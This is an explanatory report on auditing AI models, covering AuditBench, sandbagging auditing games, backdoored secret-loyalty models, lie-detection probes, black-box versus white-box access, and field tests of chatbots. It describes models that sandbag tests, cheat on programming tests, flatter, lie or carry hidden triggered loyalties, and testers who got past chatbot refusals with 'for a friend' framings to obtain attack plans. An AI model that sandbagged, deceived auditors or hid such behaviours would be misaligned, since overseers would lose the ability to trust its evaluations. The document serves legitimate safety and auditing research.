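A game with one model gives little evidence about which auditing tools work in general. AuditBench is a collection of 56 models for comparing these tools. To build it, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some copies flatter every user, while others invent citations, favour one country's interests in policy discussions, or give only positive feedback to researchers from one company. Each behaviour has four versions because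 the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

The auditor was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated a model within a fixed limit on the amount of text, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is lenient because wrong guesses weren't penalised. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

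The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the most successful tool. This tool gave the model the opening of a text without chat formatting and recorded how the model continued it. A second language model wrote many different openings and passed all the results to the agent. When the agent wrote the openings itself, it did no better than with chat, and in two thirds of those audits it never used the tool. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the number and variety of the prompts. An outsider can copy this approach without seeing inside the model, but only if the service accepts raw text, which a chat window doesn't.

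Tools for inspecting or altering activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of the two kinds of training against disclosure. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. One tool, meant to push a model towards honesty, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. It led models to admit to misconduct they had never committed, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

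Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what a tool reveals and what the agent does with it the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, the model cheated on programming tests, and a tool for reading activations came close by pointing to competitive programming. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In a more successful case, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws on AI. In audits of one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the same activation tool, but in 15 of 16 with two tools that only sent text and read the replies.

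These results don't prove that internal access has little value. Claude Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same readings. They also had to filter the raw readings heavily before the agent could use them.

How the researchers had trained the model mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents about the behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its auditing tools only on the easiest group could greatly overestimate how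 well they work.

### Models that do worse than they can

Governments and developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what precautions a model needs. If a model deliberately does badly on such a test, which researchers call sandbagging, it could be released with too few safeguards. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). In the game it describes, one team prepared five models and another tried to work out which of them were underperforming. Two were, and three were benign. Taylor and Bloom, who led the work, point out in a separate commentary that the hidden-objective game at Anthropic had included no benign models.

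The auditing team had three or four members and could inspect the models' weights. In the first phase it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune them. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
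|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team classified only Oak correctly and wrote that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". In the second phase, it classified Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its correct answer on Oak, so it got two of the five models right. Calling all five benign would have been right for three. The team's confidence percentages may be exaggerated, since a win required at least 90% confidence in identifying a sandbagging model.

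The false alarms came partly from harmless habits that the opposing team had added as distractions. Yew, which had no such habit, was a copy of a small, benign model padded with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they read its ordinary mistakes as deliberate. Lie-detection probes, which look for signs of deception in the activations, correctly flagged Cedar, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to act on them.

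Fine-tuning was the most useful method. The team trained the model repeatedly on one correctly solved task from a test, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. The team ran out of time to do this on the one test where Oak underperformed, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. A benign model can also improve with an example to learn from. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions, and the auditors counted this as evidence against it.

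This ambiguity matters less to someone who only needs to know how capable a model is. Training on a single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on the tests where they had held back, so a tester could train every model this way without deciding which ones are deceptive. The method requires a correct solution to train on, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. It also requires permission to train the model. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the project, notes that outside testers do not always get this permission.

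The auditors had done better in an earlier practice round, in which the models were simpler and the opposing team made only a token effort. Using transcripts and prompts, they identified one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the benign ones. The auditors' score in such a game therefore depends on how hard the opposing team tries. Taylor and colleagues do not present their results as detection rates, because the study had only ten models in all and a single auditing team.

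### Loyalty to one person

Lamerton and Roger built models with a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in three sizes. If a user expresses certain extreme views, the model encourages them to take harmful action on behalf of one politician. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. In test conversations that met the condition, the models encouraged such action about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% in similar conversations that didn't meet the condition, and at most 1% in conversations about a different politician.

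Lamerton and Roger then audited the models at five levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. At the second, the auditor knew that it might be secretly loyal to someone. At the third, the auditor also knew the condition that triggered the behaviour, at the fourth the politician's identity instead, and at the fifth both. For each model and level, Lamerton and Roger used five ways of prompting and collected 30 answers with each.

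At the first three levels, no answer from any model revealed the loyalty. Once the auditor knew the politician's name, the detection rate for the three main models ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and prompting method. The highest rate was 5 answers out of 30, so the differences between models mean little. Untrained versions of the same models produced no detections at any level.

Longer conversations run by an automated auditing program did not help at the lower levels. When the program was given both the politician and the condition, 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models showed the behaviour. But the smallest untrained model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. Without an untrained model for comparison, an auditor could easily have mistaken it for one trained to be loyal.

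In principle an auditor can try every plausible combination of person and condition. Lamerton and Roger used 20 conversations to test a single combination. With 100 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions, that would come to

100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

before any comparison with untrained models. And the auditor would still find nothing if the right person or condition was missing from the list.

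Reading the training data was more productive. Lamerton and Roger gave a language model 100 random conversations from each training set and asked it to rate how worrying they were. When one conversation in eight came from the set that taught the loyalty, 5 of the 7 conversations with the highest rating came from that set. When the share was one in 32, 1 of the 3 with the highest rating did. An outsider would need outside-the-box access to do this, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might write training data that looks innocent.

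The experiments were small, and the auditors used fixed, handwritten prompts for most of them. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, which they suggest might work better.

### Which faults auditors find

Auditors usually found faults that appeared in ordinary outputs and missed those that depended on a rare condition. The subgroups in the stroke models contained 6% to 13% of patients, so a random sample of 100 patients would include several who received the wrong prediction. In AuditBench, the agent reliably identified flattery through ordinary chat. It also identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but with chat alone it rarely discovered that a model praised only one company's researchers.

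Much of this follows from the rule of three. Suppose one conversation in a million meets the condition for a secret loyalty, and the model then shows that loyalty 70% of the time. An auditor who chose conversations at random would need more than four million of them for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Better prompts can shorten the search by making the condition more likely to occur. For the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, the tool that worked had the model write the user's side of the conversation. Some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

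Cedar's flaw appeared often but was still hard to recognize. The model underperformed on ordinary tests with no special prompt, so the auditors saw the fault constantly, but a wrong answer from a model that could have given the right one looks like any other wrong answer. The auditor of the stroke models knew from medicine whether a risk factor should raise or lower the predicted risk. Nobody had a comparable standard for how well Cedar should perform until fine-tuning provided one. Similarly, anyone could see the film recommendations in the hidden-objective game, but few would have guessed the reason for them.

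### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, because researchers usually plant it by training a model on a narrow set of examples, which can damage the model in ways that give it away. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, tested this with models that concealed what they knew about a subject such as athletes or wars. They trained a classifier to recognise such models from short stories the models wrote on unrelated themes. It was right 98% of the time about models trained to conceal, but only 63% of the time about models only instructed to, where guessing would score 50%. Among the largest models, with 70 billion weights or more, it did no better than chance on the instructed ones. The models trained to conceal wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, so the classifier may have been detecting poor writing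 as much as concealment.

Damage to a test model's general abilities can also make it harder to audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) recreated 80 published models with planted decision rules, using a gentler method that preserved more of the original model's abilities. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more one tool for reading activations tended to improve at recovering its rule. They also built 163 medical models with a planted bias about a patient's sex, age or race, and had an AI agent audit them. Models biased by race revealed more about the bias when they kept more of their medical accuracy, but models biased by sex revealed less when they kept more of their ability to hold a conversation. These are correlations, but they suggest that no single correction would convert a success rate on planted faults into a success rate on natural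 ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) had already found that results from tools for reading a model's internals depend strongly on how researchers train the test models.

Some planted faults may also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares 13 AuditBench models with untrained Qwen 3 14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the untrained model. Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) had found that all their Llama models showed the intended behaviour more often than untrained Llama, but that is a less strict test. Some audits might therefore fail because the model rarely shows the behaviour they are looking for.

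There are also reasons to think planted faults can be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and Bloom note that their sandbagging models had learned directly when to underperform. A model that developed the same behaviour on its own would probably have to reason about when to do it, and an auditor might be able to read that reasoning. But such a model might also adapt to attempts to expose it. Researchers also often train models not to disclose a planted fault, whereas a model with an accidental fault would not normally have had such training.

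Auditing can be much easier when a model has not been trained to hide its aims. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods Anthropic uses to audit its own models before release. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, and accused neither of two benign models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and the result is weak evidence of whether the methods would catch a saboteur that hides.

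Failing to find a planted fault is more informative than finding one. If a method misses a fault that researchers know is there, a clean result from that method cannot rule out faults of that kind. If it finds the fault, it may have benefited from side effects of the planting that a natural fault would lack. Comparisons between tools are somewhat safer, because the tools are tested on the same models, but AuditBench shows that the ranking of tools can depend on how the researchers trained those models.

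Two faults described earlier, which nobody had planted, fit the same pattern. GPT-4o's flattery appeared in everyday conversations, while the racial gaps in hiring decisions depended on realistic details in the prompt and were easier to miss.

The objection is much weaker for deliberate tampering. Someone who wants to insert a secret loyalty into an open-weight model and republish it can use the same kind of training that Lamerton and Roger used. Taylor and colleagues likewise regard their game as representative of a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators. In such cases, auditors would face the same kind of planted fault as in the experiments, though a well-funded attacker might hide it better than a small research team did.

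## Experiments that trade model access against data and computing power

Seeing inside a model helped some auditors much more than others in the planted-flaw experiments. Tools for reading activations added little in AuditBench, while fine-tuning exposed a sandbagging model that had looked safe to deploy. Auditors were arguing in early 2024 about how much access they need. Researchers have since measured how well extra queries or computing power can make up for less access.

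### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues (2024) gave five reasons for calling black-box access insufficient. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who runs an algorithmic auditing company, rejected all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She agreed that three of them were true but denied that they were flaws.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can't try every input a system might receive, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). O'Neil replied that instead of guessing, she gets all the historical data she can, from the company or through a regulator, and examines how the system treated real people.

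In *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil* (2026), an interview on the Super Data Science Podcast, O'Neil described a case against a payday lender that she worked on for the Attorney General of Illinois. The lender's staff testified that they could not remember how the business ran, so she used the lender's data to work out how it operated. Customers had to buy an insurance product with each loan, which raised the effective annual interest rate above 500%, while the legal limit was about 36%. The case settled, and she helped calculate the repayments.

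This is a strong answer for a lender or a hospital with years of recorded decisions. An unused model has no such records, and old records cannot show an attack that nobody has tried. The records also amount to outside-the-box access, so O'Neil has much more information than someone who can only send queries. She also needs the company to hand over all of them. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a company can pass a fairness test by selecting records that an auditor cannot distinguish from an honest sample.

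Casper and colleagues also object that black-box auditors cannot separately study parts of a system, such as a filter and the model behind it, and can tell developers little about how to fix a fault. O'Neil agreed on both points, but in her view an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, and locating and repairing the fault is someone else's. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to report only the fixable ones.

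Another objection is that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the system's answers to pass it. O'Neil replied that the reasoning doesn't matter as long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. But whether a system passes consistently can depend on the test conditions. The hiring models that Karvonen and Marks studied would have passed a battery that lacked realistic details about the company. O'Neil's reply also does not address developers who adjust the answers.

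The remaining objection is about explanations. Casper and colleagues note that a language model's stated reasons often do not match how it reached its decision. O'Neil agreed and thinks that explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense and that auditors should test for harm instead.

Beyond the five points in her post, Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access has benefits of its own. Auditors can use a model's internal values to calculate which inputs will make it fail, and can fine-tune it to bring out abilities that its training has suppressed. They may also find evidence that a fault is absent. For example, if a classifier cannot predict from a model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This is stronger evidence than a set of harmless-looking answers.

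### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replaced the human auditor with a small neural network, which they call a probe. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones. They then varied three resources:

- **Access.** The probe starts with black-box access, then also gets the numerical score or word probabilities behind each output, and then the activations of one internal layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
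- **Data.** This is the number of queries to the audited model.
- **Computing power.** This is the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable weights.

For every combination of the three, they trained the probe 64 times with different random choices and recorded how well it did. The results can be plotted with queries on one axis, access on the other and audit quality as the height. A level curve, like a contour line on a map, joins the combinations that give equally good audits. Where the curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less access with more queries, but where it runs parallel to the access axis, extra access makes no difference.

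The experiments measured the quality of fairness-gap estimates with the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimate and the true value. If the true gap is 10 points in two audits and the estimates are 12 and 7, the errors are 2 and 3, and the mean absolute error is 2.5 points, or 0.025. The experiments measured how well a probe separates lies from honest replies with AUROC, which is called AUC in the BAFA experiments. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

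### Fairness gaps depend on data and computing power

For the first task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on invented data, each with five inputs and three internal layers. During training, the researchers rewarded or penalised unequal treatment so that the gap in treatment varied widely across classifiers. The probe had to estimate a classifier's gap using between 4 and 100 queries.

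A larger probe reduced the mean absolute error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

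The benefit of computing power may not extend to an ordinary audit. The probe learned from 1,155 similar classifiers whose gaps the researchers knew, and a larger probe could make better use of those examples. A regulator auditing one bank's model has no such examples. If the regulator just counts acceptances, the sampling error depends on the number of queries, and more computing power doesn't reduce it.

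### Manipulated answers require access

In the second task, the provider sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. The probe had to determine whether a response belonged to the query. Goyal and colleagues made the cheating hard to notice by choosing a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "no" looks the same whichever input produced it. This result agrees with the proof by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues that an auditor with a single source of answers cannot detect a careful manipulation.

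On average across data amounts and probe sizes, access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08. Adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. That layer probably helps because it retains input details that later layers discard. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

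The value of access also depended on how carefully the provider cheated. In a side test, Goyal and colleagues substituted the nearest input that had the opposite answer, without matching the confidence. These inputs were borderline cases with scores close to zero, so the score alone was enough to detect the substitution almost perfectly.

An auditor limited to yes-or-no answers can bring in outside information, which the probe could not, for example through check queries or a comparison with the public service. The experiment shows that without outside information, more queries of the same kind do not help.

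### Lies in language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from the public dataset Liars' Bench. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

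The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe receives | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus six internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With 3,000 transcripts and no access to internal layers, the probe reached 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it reached 0.98. Access to five more layers added very little. At 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 at any level of access.

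A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can catch more than twice as many lies as one with 0.90. If the scores of lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the auditor sets the threshold so that only 1% of honest replies are wrongly flagged, the detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches about 30% of lies and the one with 0.98 catches about 72%.

How well extra data made up for reduced access also varied between models. For Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave 0.86, about the same as 100 transcripts with one internal layer (0.85), so ten times as much data made up for the missing layer. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one layer gave 0.98, while 3,000 without it gave only 0.88. An access requirement based on tests of one of these models could be wrong for the other.

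The figures for text alone probably understate what a black-box auditor could do. The probe received little more than a scrambled count of the words in each question and reply. Every lie in this dataset is a wrong answer to a factual question, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could identify nearly all of them from the text. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

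### Unfamiliar kinds of lie

An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model will lie, so Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lie without retraining. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In the second, the model deliberately picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, it misdescribes its own character.

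With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 4% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

More access sometimes made the results worse. On deliberately wrong multiple-choice answers, the probe for Llama scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with all the internal layers, which is no better than guessing. Mistral's score fell from 0.56 to 0.47, while Qwen's barely changed. On the other kinds of lie, more access generally helped. For probes with internal layers, more training data also lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028, though it helped in some cases.

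Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe overfitted, meaning it learned details peculiar to its training examples. All the lies in those examples came from models instructed to deceive. Internal activations may carry traces of that instruction, and the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction more than the lying. A model that lies without being told to would not show those traces. The researchers had reduced the word probabilities to eight numbers, which left fewer such details to learn. They did not test the explanation directly, but it also fits Llama's results, where the smallest drop was on lies about its own character, some of which followed an instruction to lie.

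Liars' Bench suggests another approach to detecting unfamiliar lies. To decide whether a reply was a lie, the benchmark first established the model's usual answer by asking it the same or a similar question under neutral conditions. An auditor could do the same using only queries and look for answers that change with the user's stated purpose, although a model that also lied under neutral conditions would pass.

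### Better methods can replace access

Access to output probabilities can make it cheaper to detect when a provider has altered a model, and make detection more accurate. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, some with only a single step of fine-tuning. Its grey-box test sends the letter "x" several times and compares the probabilities of the possible first words of the reply. This test reached an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.670 for an existing black-box test that compares longer answers to 25 prompts. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check for a year would cost $0.14 with the grey-box test and $146 with the black-box one.

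A black-box quiz of 100 algebra questions came much closer, with an AUROC of 0.878, but would cost $332 a year. These results suggest that an auditor without access to word probabilities could recover most of the accuracy, but at more than 2,000 times the price.

Two months later, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) described a black-box test that performed about as well as the grey-box one, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box tests. It uses inputs for which the two most probable first words are almost equally probable. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives its most probable word every time, so a small change to the weights doesn't change the answer. If two words are tied, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change can break the tie. The paper proved that as the temperature approaches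 zero, a small change becomes easier to detect from an input with a tie, but undetectable from an input with one clearly most probable word.

To find such inputs, the auditor sends many random ones three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later, the auditor resends the inputs it kept and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. Choosing inputs this way improves the audit without requiring more access to the model.

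### Which audits need more access

O'Neil's position is strongest when the harm lies in the outcomes. She says in the interview that it is hard to prove that a biased hiring system harmed one particular woman, but much easier to show, with enough data, that the system treats women worse. The fairness experiment supports her, since access to internal layers added little. But it used small classifiers and synthetic data, so it gives only weak evidence about large hiring systems.

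Casper and colleagues are right that outputs alone can be worthless when a provider manipulates them, and the lie experiment suggests that even one internal layer can be very informative. However, the poor results on unfamiliar lies show that more access does not guarantee a better audit. Goyal and colleagues also tested only part of the case for white-box access. They used a probe to read activations but did not fine-tune the model, search for inputs that make it fail or consult the developer's documents. The sandbagging game is better evidence for the value of fine-tuning.

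Access also gives a dishonest provider more to falsify. Le Merrer and Tredan point out that black-box methods work on any system, whereas methods that use inside information must fit the particular model and rely on the provider to disclose that information truthfully. In the manipulation experiment, the activations were real but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing convincing activations for many layers to be harder than changing a yes to a no, but they did not test a provider that tried. Le Merrer and Tredan argue that auditors should depend on as little inside information as possible, and that the law should let auditors check what they do use, for example by examining data on the provider's servers.

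## Field tests of deployed chatbots

Most outside testers of commercial chatbots have only black-box access, but an ordinary account lets them test the whole product, including the filters and account settings that experiments on a bare model leave out. Charities, broadcasters and government investigators regularly publish such field tests, often with a striking number in the headline. These numbers are hard to compare because the tests measure different things.

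A single example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Estimating how often it happens under a chosen set of prompts takes many tries. How often users meet the failure depends on what they ask as well as on how the chatbot answers:

rate users meet = Σ (share of conversations on topic *i*) × (failure rate on topic *i*)

where the sum runs over all topics. Outsiders can estimate the failure rates by asking questions, but usually only the company has the logs that show how common each topic is. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 26% of messages from people in crisis, and one conversation in 500 contains such a message. Then the failure occurs in about one conversation in 1,900. With ten million conversations a day, that is about 5,200 failures daily.

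### Designing a field audit

Testers first choose a harm and decide what a good answer would look like. *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the procedure used by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for children. The group asks the company for information, lists the product's features and writes a test plan. Where it can, it tests on accounts set up for children or teenagers, with the age protections switched on. Researchers play teenagers who range from curious to provocative, and often repeat a prompt because the answers vary.

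For the most severe harms, it also sets a pass mark, which currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear disclosures of a crisis. If testers fix such a mark before they see the results, they can't adjust it to get the verdict they want.

Testers should send the prompts over several days and, for a product sold worldwide, in several languages. A hundred prompts sent in one afternoon may all be affected by the same temporary fault, and a filter that works in English may fail in Welsh.

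Someone then has to grade the answers, and two competent graders may disagree. Some of their agreement will be luck, which researchers often correct for with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark a quarter of the answers as failures and agree on 90% of all the answers. If each had marked a quarter at random, they would still have agreed on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% on average. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.625) / 0.375, or 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

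Anyone who wants to repeat the test needs the prompts, dates, account settings and grading rules. But if the testers publish all of this, the company can fix its answers to those prompts without fixing its answers to similar ones. Prompts about dangerous subjects may also be harmful in themselves.

### The product and the developer interface

Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, explains in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most evaluations send prompts to the model through its API because apps require accounts and limit automated use. These tests often leave out the product's system prompt, safety filters, crisis messages, memory and parental controls, so the results may not apply to the product teenagers use.

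Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as three teenagers on ChatGPT and received dangerous advice within minutes, according to the group's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. They got past refusals by claiming the request was for a friend or a presentation. For a larger sample, they used the API and judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to Altiorem's summary, *Fake friend*.

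The conversations show what could happen, while the 53% is a failure rate for the group's own prompts, sent through the API. Only testing the same prompts in the app can determine its failure rate, which could be lower if the app's filters block some answers or higher if its memory of earlier chats makes the model more compliant.

### Covert tests by the US government

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help someone plan an attack. It released the results to the public on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its investigators posed as ordinary users, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026).

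GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because usage statistics showed they were the most used platforms in April 2026, according to the news article *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). After talking with experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and ran the test once per platform. GAO identifies the platforms only by letter in its results.

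All four produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

To judge whether the plans were feasible, GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a fire department's bomb squad commander, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Such a check can't go much further, since nobody can try out the plan. It doesn't show how many people who had the plan would have the skill to carry it out.

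The tests show that the failure was possible on all four platforms, and four successes in four attempts are unlikely to be luck. But each attempt was a long effort by investigators determined to succeed, so the result doesn't measure how often a single message would cause the failure. GAO also notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The tests can't be used to rank the platforms, because each platform was tested only once and the tests used two different scenarios.

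GAO also states that the information was not new, and that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of the weeks or months it would otherwise take. Much of the added danger comes from the time saved. Measuring that time would require a second team with the same skills to attempt the same task using only a search engine.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of protection and have made improvements since the spring. Some of those layers may act only after a conversation ends. Bot Mutiny notes, for example, that OpenAI says it referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A covert test that stops once the tester has a plan cannot measure whether the company would have reported the user to the police in time.

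GAO redacted the details of its methods and results to prevent misuse, so outside researchers cannot repeat the tests. It shared its findings with companies that asked, and those developers can act on them.

In an earlier, larger investigation, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers planning violence in hundreds of tests of ten chatbots in November and December 2025. They used the default free versions, according to SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026). Repeated tests let investigators estimate a failure rate for each chatbot. This is more informative than the headline figure of eight out of ten, which doesn't distinguish a chatbot that helped nearly every time from one that helped occasionally.

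### Test accounts for teenagers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that ChatGPT classifies as belonging to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised alerts to parents about dangerous chats, a tutoring mode that parents could schedule, and less behaviour that imitates a friend. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teen accounts shortly before the launch and repeated the tests afterwards. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, gives the results of more than 4,000 prompts, about half from each period.

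ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay in the tests and did not generally give instructions for self-harm or extreme dieting. It was less reliable at referring teenagers to someone who could help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical service. After the launch, ChatGPT offered such a resource in 74% of these cases, slightly less than the 77% before it and far below the 95% pass mark. The share of answers that encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

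Hotlines changed much more, and in different directions for different topics:

| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Answers naming a hotline before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 | 33% | 23% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI disputed this, saying that its own larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

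Both statements can be true. Common Sense Media measured how ChatGPT answered a fixed list of prompts, while OpenAI reported what its users saw, and real teenagers may raise different topics from those in the test. Suppose teenagers in crisis wrote only about depression and substance use. Based on the rates in the table, the overall rate would rise from 16% to 47% if 80% of their messages were about substance use, but fall from 51% to 14% if 80% were about depression. Outsiders would need OpenAI's figures for each topic to reconcile the two statements.

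The psychiatrists had also judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, yet ChatGPT offered one in response to 27 of them. A chatbot could meet the pass mark by adding a hotline number to every answer, and prompts like these help detect that. Common Sense Media worries that teenagers who see many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them.

The dispute over parental alerts is harder to resolve. Testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They held conversations of up to an hour that explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. During the main tests, which ran for weeks on other accounts, parent accounts received four alerts. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes.

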